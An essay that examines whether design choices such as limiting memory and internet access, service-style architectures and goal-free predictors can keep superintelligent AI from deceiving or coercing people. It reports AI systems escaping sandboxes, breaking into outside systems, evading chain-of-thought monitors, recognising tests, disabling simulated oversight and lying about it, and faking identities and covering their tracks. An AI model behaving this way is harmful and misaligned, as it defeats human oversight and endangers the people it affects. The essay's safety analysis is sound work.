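# Whether early design choices can prevent deception and coercion by superintelligent AI

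## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) company preparing its next model has to decide whether to give it long-term memory and open internet access. With memory, the model could use what it learned on one job in later jobs. With internet access, it could look up current prices, download software and write to people. Customers want both, but both would also help a system working against the company's wishes, because it could keep a plan from one session to the next and act on computers the company does not own. The company makes this decision while its staff can still correct the model or switch it off.

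OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has already had to decide whether to allow its models internet access. In July 2026 several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September OpenAI found that another system had reached an outside firm's chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, and paused training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that training resumed in October with internet access blocked, and that OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) bases the decision on the current state of alignment research (the study of how to make models behave as intended), monitoring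 and internet security.

Memory is less settled, partly because the word covers two designs. In today's products, a system that appears to remember its user is reading selected notes, as *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains. The underlying model stays the same, because developers freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes an alternative, continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights as people use it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an early version in 2025. Their models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights, and one small model went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving more than 70%. A company that approves memory may therefore be approving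 either a file that staff can read and delete or a model that keeps changing after its last safety test.

Both decisions are design choices: decisions developers make about how to build, train or deploy a system before the harm in question is possible. Here, the harm is that a far more capable successor takes power from people by deceiving them (leading them systematically into false beliefs) or coercing them (making credible threats). To succeed, such a system would need certain conditions, such as a goal to pursue and, probably, either reasoning that nobody reads or something to threaten people with. The question is whether developers can deliberately block those conditions before they form.

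### Superintelligence, takeover and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem of controlling such systems to a wide public. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The domains that matter most for this question are those in which people compete, such as persuasion, strategy, computer security and scientific research. In Bostrom's account, a system that reasoned no better than a competent engineer, but thousands of times faster, could qualify, and so could a large network of human-level systems that shared their thoughts and memories.

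Takeover means that AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer reverse it. It could happen suddenly, or gradually as institutions become unable to function without them. It does not require robots. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the most destructive people in history did their damage largely with words, and that a capable enough system with an internet connection could copy itself to other machines, raise money by theft or blackmail, and persuade people on a large scale. A takeover differs from a bad incident because it is irreversible. The Hugging Face breach was a serious failure of containment, but OpenAI afterwards patched software, tightened its networks and continued to decide what its models may do.

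A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The term does not imply malice. It also excludes misuse, in which a model serves a user's harmful aim, such as fraud, and error, such as a wrong answer given for lack of knowledge. Misalignment can be undramatic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because, in the company's words, it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". A model that does more than its user authorised may be trying only to finish the task. The worry about superintelligence is that a similar gap between intended and actual aims would matter far more in a system that could outmanoeuvre the people trying to close it.

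An agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A system that searches, compares, books and pays when a user tells it to arrange a trip is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about train times hardly counts as one. Memory and web access, the two items in the opening case, are among the tools that turn a chatbot into an agent, so a decision about them is also a decision about how much the system can do unsupervised.

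### How developers make a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes building a current model as a series of stages. Developers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. They first collect text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates, and may filter out harmful content or dangerous knowledge.

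Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the weights set the strength of the connections between them. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make a better output more likely. A language model's task is typically to predict the next piece of text. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During that time the network comes to represent patterns that no engineer specified, at first word associations and eventually much of the knowledge of the world needed to continue a sentence well.

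The resulting model is knowledgeable but not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The scores may come from human judgements of which answer is better or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs correctly. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This text, called the chain of thought, gives people something to read besides the final answer.

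Last, developers connect the model to other software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. An agent's surrounding software, called scaffolding, supplies tools such as a memory store, a browser and computer control.

Developers train these systems because nobody knows how to write rules for most of what people want from them. Programmers tried for decades to specify by hand how to translate a paragraph or recognise a face, and learning from examples turned out to work far better. But training gives developers only indirect control over the result. They cannot add or delete a line in the program that reads "be honest" or "seek influence". Instead, they choose the data, the examples and the scores, and then test the resulting model. A score records what the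 model did on the training tasks but not why, so a model that answers truthfully and a model that has learned to give the answers its graders prefer can receive the same score wherever the graders cannot tell the difference.

Engineers do write the code around a model that decides whether it can open a web page, keep a file or spend money, and they can rewrite that code later. But the restrictions they write may not work. After the July breach, OpenAI cut most of its training environment's outside connections, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost all of them that gave limited internet access.

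Which choices count as early therefore depends on the stage of development. A developer who wants a model never to have seen certain material has to decide before pre-training, and reversing that decision may mean repeating months of work on a project that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can decide whether to give the model web access as late as the week of release, and can withdraw it the week after, at least while the system runs on the company's own computers.

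### Why different goals can lead to the same behaviour

The argument from instrumental convergence, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed, gives a reason to expect that many unintended aims would be harmful. A system whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would have a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its chances. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down or giving it a different goal, because either would keep it from finishing the work. The same reasons would apply if its goal were to produce paperclips or increase the return on a pension fund. Keeping power and avoiding shutdown help achieve a great many goals, including goals that have nothing to do with power. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2018 that the human appetite for dominance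 is a product of natural selection, and that an AI system need not share it. The argument does not depend on that appetite, but it does require the system to have goals that extend beyond its current task, to plan well enough to see what would further them, and to judge that resistance would serve them better than cooperation. People who accept this logic still disagree about whether systems made in the way just described will meet those requirements.

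### Three claims that are easy to run together

The
 statement "good design can keep superintelligence from taking over" contains at least three claims: that developers can block the conditions for successful deception and coercion, that they will, and that blocking them is enough.

Whether developers *can* block the condition is a technical question. In the opening case, it depends on whether engineers who decide to cut a model off from the internet succeed, and whether they would still succeed against a system better than they are at finding flaws. It also matters whether a model without memory or web access is still worth having, since a restriction that defeats the product's purpose blocks the condition only trivially.

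Whether developers *will* make design choices that could prevent deception and coercion depends on money, competition, law and judgement. A company may know how to restrict its model but decide not to because a rival's model has no such restriction. More than one company can build powerful models, so one developer's caution does not ensure that the others will be careful.

Blocking might not be enough. The list of conditions might be incomplete, and a superintelligence, by definition, might find a route its makers had not thought of. People might also give up control without anyone deceiving or threatening them. In late 2026 several commentators were debating a deliberate handover of the future to AI. Many of them opposed it but expected strong pressure towards it. If such a handover were irreversible, it would be a takeover in the sense used here, even if the system receiving control were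 perfectly honest.

The claims form a chain, which one can write as a product:

P(design prevents takeover) = P(can) × P(will, given can) × P(enough, given that they did)

Someone who assigns each factor a probability of 90% should assign the whole about 73%, and 70% for each gives about 34%. These figures are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. The product is also not the overall chance of avoiding takeover, because superintelligent systems might never arrive, or might have no dangerous aims whatever their makers did. The formula is useful because it shows that good evidence for one factor doesn't change the others. For example, a laboratory demonstration that a safeguard works is evidence for "can" but almost no evidence for "will".

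Public argument tends to blend the three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the size of the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments choose to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists factors including how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The first two belong mainly to "can" and the last to "will". He grants that the risks never reach zero, but adds that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", which is also a claim about "enough". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the larger conclusion more than he argues for it.

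Other critics want to stop earlier. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Someone could support such a ban because they think safe design is impossible, or because they think it is possible but don't trust companies to do it. These are different disagreements with Amodei, and different evidence would bear on each.

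### AI in late 2026

In November 2026 the leading American developers released new flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and three of Google's Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as the company's first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how far a model could contribute to building better AI. The same document reports that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. None of these models is superintelligent as defined above. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain",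 but the definition requires virtually all domains. In *AI #197*, thezvi judges Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many respects. Developers have also begun to hold some work back. OpenAI trains its frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access, and Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

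## What a machine would need in order to deceive or coerce

Developers who want to block the conditions for deception and coercion have to know what those conditions are. Everyday usage is little help, because people say that a chatbot lied when it gave them a wrong train time, or that an airline held them to ransom when it raised its fares, and neither could contribute to a takeover.

### Deception, error and persuasion

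Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives and actions. The definition refers only to outputs and their effects, so it applies whether or not a machine has intentions or experiences. The word "systematically" excludes most errors, which follow no consistent pattern. But some errors are consistent. For example, a model whose training data ended before a timetable changed will mislead every traveller in the same way. That error stops when someone gives the model the new timetable, whereas a deceptive system would find another way to produce the false belief, because the belief serves an aim.

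Honest persuasion can also change beliefs dramatically, but the audience would still be persuaded if they knew everything the persuader knows. A seller who mentions a car's new tyres but not its cracked engine fails this test, even though every sentence is true.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that is a hard case for the behavioural definition of deception. Models trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without becoming better at producing correct answers. Nobody had told the models to mislead, and they may have had no internal distinction between a true answer and a convincing one. The definition still counts this as deception because the evaluators regularly ended up with false beliefs and the training rewarded that outcome. Someone who reserves the word for deliberate lying will object, but the evaluators would approve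 bad work under either definition, which is what matters to a developer relying on their approval.

To deceive people, a system needs some grasp of what they already believe and will find plausible. It also needs an aim that the false belief serves, and it has to hide the deception until that belief has had its effect. How long that takes varies widely. A false answer in a test has to go undetected only until someone records the score, but a system hiding its aims while it gained control of a company's servers might have to get through months of audits, and a single slip could end the attempt.

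### How well current systems change minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

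The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than randomly chosen members of an online panel did. They beat the top finishers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

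In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that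 were inaccurate.

The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, so these results don't show that the models were trying to deceive. They do suggest that a deceptive system could manage with a fairly crude model of its audience if it could talk fast enough. They also point to a simple design choice, because slowing the models' messages to human speed removed their advantage over the best human persuaders, though the models still persuaded as well as those people did.

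The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. A system that needed people to hold a false belief for a year would probably have to keep talking to them.

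### Coercion, threats and bargaining

Coercion means getting someone to comply by a credible threat to make them worse off. Most recent philosophical work on it starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version of his analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
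4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Suppose a system has copied a hospital's patient records and tells the administrator that it will publish them if she shuts it down. If she believes the message and leaves the system running for that reason, it has coerced her. If she shuts it down anyway, it has only attempted coercion. Many alarming outputs are not even attempts. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". The message made no demand, and there was no sign that the chatbot could do any of these things.

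Nozick's analysis also leaves out direct force. A system that seized a data centre without first making a threat would not be coercing anyone in his sense, but the access it needed for the seizure would also let it threaten one credibly. A safeguard that denies a system this access therefore guards against both the seizure and the threat.

Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart because in both, P will do something if and only if Q does A. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her purse, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday if a customer keeps his money. Nozick distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. The robber is making a threat because people aren't normally hurt for keeping their purses, while the travel agent is making an offer because people don't normally get holidays without paying.

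However, expectations can change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a worse offer (*Coercion*, course handout, 2026). An AI purchasing agent that threatens to buy elsewhere unless a supplier cuts its price is also bargaining.

Nozick tested the baseline on a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, since refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion shaped the later debate, asks instead whether the proposal would leave the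 recipient worse off than he *ought* to be, and whether he has any reasonable choice but to give in. Both approaches make the definition partly moral, but they keep it usable. If "worse off" meant only "worse off than yesterday", a system that routinely harmed people could never threaten them with more of the same.

A coercer needs leverage, meaning control over something the target values. It also needs a credible threat, which means the target must believe both that refusing will bring harm and that giving in will avert it. And it must be able to survive retaliation. If the hospital's engineers can switch the system off and delete the stolen records within a minute of reading the message, the administrator has little to fear unless copies of the system are running on computers that nobody can find.

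### When an attempt would make sense

A system could have all these means but no reason to use them. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to rationally seek power as a step towards some further goal.

He begins with agency. The system's plans have to drive its behaviour, which takes more than the ability to plan on request. It has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also know enough about the world, and search widely enough, for its candidate plans to include seizing power. His next requirements concern the system's goals. It has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a time span long enough both to gain power and to use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers,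 but it has no time to do so.

Carlsmith thinks existing agents already satisfy many of these requirements, and that commercial demand will produce more agents that do. Customers want systems that can grow a company over five years or manage a pension. He is less sure about the time span of the agents' goals, since many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial case for goals without a time limit.

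His third group of conditions concerns incentives, and here he thinks that earlier work, including some of his own, was too vague. It is not enough that power would be useful. The best plan for seizing it has to beat the best alternative. Carlsmith compares the choice to that of an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She weighs what she could steal against the chance and cost of getting caught, her dislike of theft, and how satisfied she is with her salary. One can write the comparison roughly as

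p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > N

where p is the chance of success, S and F are the values the system places on success and failure, I is its aversion to the acts required along the way, and N is the value of the best option that involves no power grab. Take S = 100, F = 0, I = 10 and N = 60, on an arbitrary scale. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success exceeds 70%. If developers make ordinary cooperation more satisfying, so that N = 80, the threshold rises to 90%. If N + I exceeds 100, no chance of success is high enough.

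Developers can therefore work on both a system's values, which Carlsmith calls *motivation control*, and what it is able to do, which he calls *option control*. He thinks the field focuses too much on extreme versions of each. Societies similarly prevent crime both by teaching children that theft is wrong and by locking doors, and neither has to work perfectly.

The combination stops working if one system becomes so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Then p is close to 1, so failure hardly matters. The aversion I shrinks as well, because the system can pick a route that involves nothing it dislikes. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI advances very fast, but thinks people may be able to avoid it with the help of other powerful AI systems, which would bring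 their own dangers.

According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. They break the environment down into the importance of what the system interacts with (a power grid, say), the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has authority to take. Carlsmith's agency requirements fall mostly under capabilities and his goal requirements under propensity, while his incentives depend on both propensity and environment.

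The three factors cover a system that undermines human control because a person told it to, whereas Carlsmith's account addresses a system pursuing its own ends. But the three factors have no obvious place for N, the attractiveness of cooperating. A developer who used only them might restrict a system as far as possible without asking whether the restrictions also made cooperation less attractive to it.

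### Whether the motive arises by default

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts this but denies that it shows what AI systems will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

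Some researchers have tried to support the argument with theorems. Thorstad examines a result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which counts the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general version, in which the agent does better under most rearrangements of the rewards by taking whichever action keeps more futures open.

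Thorstad first replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link between the two. He then imagines giving the agent another option, "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. Either the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

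Thorstad's last objection is the most fundamental. If a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, we can swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't show he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training sets values at random. Thorstad adds that when he gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is weaker evidence, since a system with bad aims and good judgement would give the same answer.

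*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defends part of the original idea. Tarsney treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. For several precise versions of this definition, he proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

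Tarsney also proves that many pairs of positions have no ranking that holds regardless of an agent's goals. An agent that is content with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few good ones. This ambiguity largely disappears for absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome at will) or anything close to it. Most agents that maximise expected value would find such power tempting unless their alternatives were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to pursue it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world where even the strongest agents cannot hope to gain such power.

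Tarsney's reply does not answer Thorstad's last objection. Tarsney assumes ignorance about an agent's goals, and says he has not argued that the goals of real systems will resemble random ones. Which goals training produces is an empirical question that no theorem settles. But his result on near-absolute power agrees with Carlsmith's analysis of incentives, and it implies that keeping systems far from any realistic chance of taking over also weakens their reason to try.

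### What systems of late 2026 can already do

Few tests measure these conditions directly, so the assessments below rest mainly on incidents and laboratory results. Some of the evidence from Bengio and colleagues dates from early 2026 or earlier, so it may understate what newer models can do.

| Condition | Met in late 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the audience | Largely, in text | Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than experts, though apparently through volume of claims |
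| Aim that a false belief serves | Within single tasks | Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight to reach an assigned goal, then made false statements about it |
| Lasting concealment | Sometimes in tests; unknown over months | GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests |
| Leverage | Where a system has been given access or can break in | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July |
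| Credible threat | Not shown outside tests | A chatbot's threatening message is not evidence that it can carry out the threat |
| Surviving retaliation | Not shown | Models struggled with the identity checks needed to rent computers; OpenAI could still pause training |
| Planning and persistence | In part | Agents lost track of long tasks in early 2026, but the July breach took several steps |
| Goals with a long time span | Unclear | Many commercial tasks are short, though Carlsmith expects demand for longer ones |
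| Incentives that favour takeover | Probably not | An attempt would very likely fail, and developers could retrain or withdraw the system |

Machines are clearly closer to being able to deceive than to coerce. A system can mislead an evaluator with text alone, but threatening a company that controls its computers would probably get it switched off. This could change quickly, because coercion depends heavily on the system's access, which developers and customers can expand within hours.

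### When safeguards fail together

Takeover by a given route requires all of that route's conditions, so blocking any one of them is enough. This makes layers of safeguards attractive. Suppose takeover needs two conditions, concealed plans and access to outside computers, and the safeguard against each fails one time in ten. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

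Suppose two safeguards each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. If both fail from the same cause, the second fails whenever the first does, so the chance stays at one in ten and the second safeguard adds no protection.

Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a shared cause defeats both safeguards 5% of the time, and separate faults account for the rest of each safeguard's one-in-ten failure rate. The chance of a double failure is then about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% for independent safeguards. A shared cause could arise if a company used copies of one AI model to check both safeguards, or hurried both through before the same release date. A model that recognised tests could also make both safeguards look sound until they were needed. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers worry about correlated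 failures among AI agents but have little empirical evidence on them so far.

A system needs to meet all the conditions for either deception or coercion, but not for both. Making coercion impossible would not prevent deception. If each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one would get past them would be about one in fifty.

### Losing control without lies or threats

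People could also lose control without any system deceiving or threatening anyone. Bengio and colleagues call this *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer direct what happens.

Suppose a tax authority uses an AI system to flag suspicious returns. The system makes fewer mistakes than the staff, so the authority lets it rank the cases and later decide them. The authority stops training new inspectors because they would have nothing to do. Fifteen years later, nobody there can check a decision or collect the tax without the system, even though its advice was accurate and the managers' choice was sensible at every step.

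None of the conditions for deception or coercion applies here. The system does not need to have its own aim, conceal anything or hold leverage that it intends to use. Making it more honest might even speed up the process, since people rely more on advisers who have proved trustworthy.

The managers of a single office have not lost control, because they could hire and train inspectors again. What they have lost falls short of a takeover, which has to be irreversible. This would be much less true if hospitals, banks, power companies and armies had all done the same and each depended on the others' systems to function. To reverse course, a country would then have to go without essential services for years, which few governments would attempt. The dependence would also give leverage to any misaligned system that later took over the work, even if that system had done nothing to acquire it.

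## Building systems that do not pursue goals of their own

A system with no aims of its own would gain nothing by deceiving or threatening people, however capable it was. Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both argued that machines will have no urge to rule us unless somebody builds it in. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Humans seek dominance because natural selection rewarded ancestors who sought it.
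2. Intelligence does not bring that appetite with it, so a machine could have the intelligence alone.
3. Natural selection does not produce AI systems, so they will seek power only if someone builds in the drive to do so.
4. Developers have no reason to build it in.
5. Superintelligent machines will therefore not try to take power.

Few critics dispute steps 1 and 2, but the argument from instrumental convergence is an objection to step 3. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that even a robot built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. That may be true, but it makes safety depend on designers choosing objectives and safeguards well rather than on the machine's lack of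 an evolutionary past.

The way models are trained is also a reason to doubt step 3. Language models learn from what people write, and people have goals, including staying alive and gaining influence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that a model can absorb those goals along with grammar and reasoning. They also doubt step 4, because some people might deliberately give a system a goal of self-preservation, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they just want a more humanlike companion.

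Pursuing an assigned task can lead an AI system to deceive people, even without a drive to dominate. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a 2026 cybersecurity test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. While pursuing its assigned goal, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, but it is not evidence that the model wanted anything beyond finishing the task.

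Step 2 still holds despite these objections, and it is the step that matters to designers. If intelligence and goals are separable, developers may be able to build highly intelligent systems that have hardly any goals of their own.

### Drexler's services and specialists

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the debate went wrong by picturing superintelligence as a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task and deliver the result. A translation service, one of his examples, could be far better than any human translator without having long-term plans. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could do, including developing new services. Some of them might be agents, but people would order them as products for a purpose, and the progress of the whole collection would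 not depend on them.

Drexler denies that such a collection amounts to one big agent, even if each part behaves rationally within its own task. He also uses a common premise of the takeover argument against it. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a very high level can serve a small, bounded goal, and bounded goals give a system much less reason to acquire power. His design removes one of the conditions for takeover, goals with a long time span. People would have to divide up large problems and make the strategic decisions themselves, but Drexler thinks customers would lose little, because they are paying for the service. He accepts that the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that researchers still need to work out how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

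An earlier proposal of his goes further and limits what each component knows. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from a difficult situation: AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, commercial demand guarantees their use, and nobody knows how to make superintelligent agents safe. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something.) His method has five steps:

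1. Engineers set an existing AI system the task of building the *smallest* system that can still learn new subjects and improve AI.
2. The shrinking strips out facts, because facts take up space and a good learner can pick them up later. No amount of intelligence will let a system guess the vocabulary of Chinese, so once the vocabulary is gone it stays gone until someone supplies it.
3. Engineers teach copies of this nearly empty learner one speciality each and record everything they put in.
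4. After a job, they can restart a specialist from a saved copy, so that it does not accumulate information from one task to the next.
5. They link several specialists to solve larger problems, with another component translating and filtering what passes between them and the users.

A system built this way might design hypersonic aircraft better than any human, yet know no human language and nothing about politics. It would lack the model of its audience that it would need to deceive people, and restarting it would remove the persistence needed for a long plan.

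A hostile system might hide a plan inside the structures the small learner needs. Drexler responds that the process can build new, compact structures that do the same work, and that engineers can discard a needlessly complicated part without understanding it. This works only if the system doing the shrinking is trustworthy. He therefore assumes that the ability to improve AI arrives before dangerous agency, or that engineers can return to an early, harmless version and develop it differently.

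The way models are trained in 2026 makes that assumption doubtful. A language model learns about people in pre-training, long before it can do AI research, and GPT-6.2 Astra already shows signs of recognising tests. Any model good enough to do the distilling will probably know a great deal about the people supervising it. Drexler had relaxed the restriction by 2019, when he argued that broad knowledge of the world is compatible with a safe focus on one task. One reason to relax it is that a translator who knows nothing about the world makes bad mistakes.

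### A scientist that only predicts

Bengio's proposal tries to remove an AI's goals while keeping its broad knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, so a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a risk of takeover. Their design, Scientist AI, has no goals and can only output probabilities.

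Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. The weight on each theory T, given data D, follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The first factor on the right is how well the theory predicts the data. The second is its prior probability, which halves with every extra bit the theory takes to write down. To answer a question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

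P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain the training data equally well, and a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. Scientist AI should report 20%. An ordinary network can settle on either theory, so it might report zero.

The data also need special treatment, because most of them are things people said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company declaring that its product is safe. The system records that the company made this statement on a certain date, and treats whether the product is safe as a separate question. This lets the system learn from lies, boasts and threats without learning to produce them.

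*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal argument. Its central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, meaning that nothing in training may reward the model, called the Predictor, for what happens after people see its answers. Training a chatbot on user ratings would violate this requirement, because it favours answers that have a certain effect on users. So would choosing between two saved versions of the Predictor based on their record after release. Developers may add later observations to a future model's training data, but the current model learns only from a fixed dataset.

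The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, which creates a problem when a prediction can make itself true. Suppose that announcing "this bank will fail" would start a run and make it fail, while announcing "this bank is sound" would calm depositors and save it. Either prediction would come true if announced, so whoever picks between them has power over the bank. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate what would follow from each announcement. Separate code, the *scaffold*, then chooses by written criteria that people can audit. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes, this moves the choice from the Predictor to the scaffold, where people can see it, but does not remove it.

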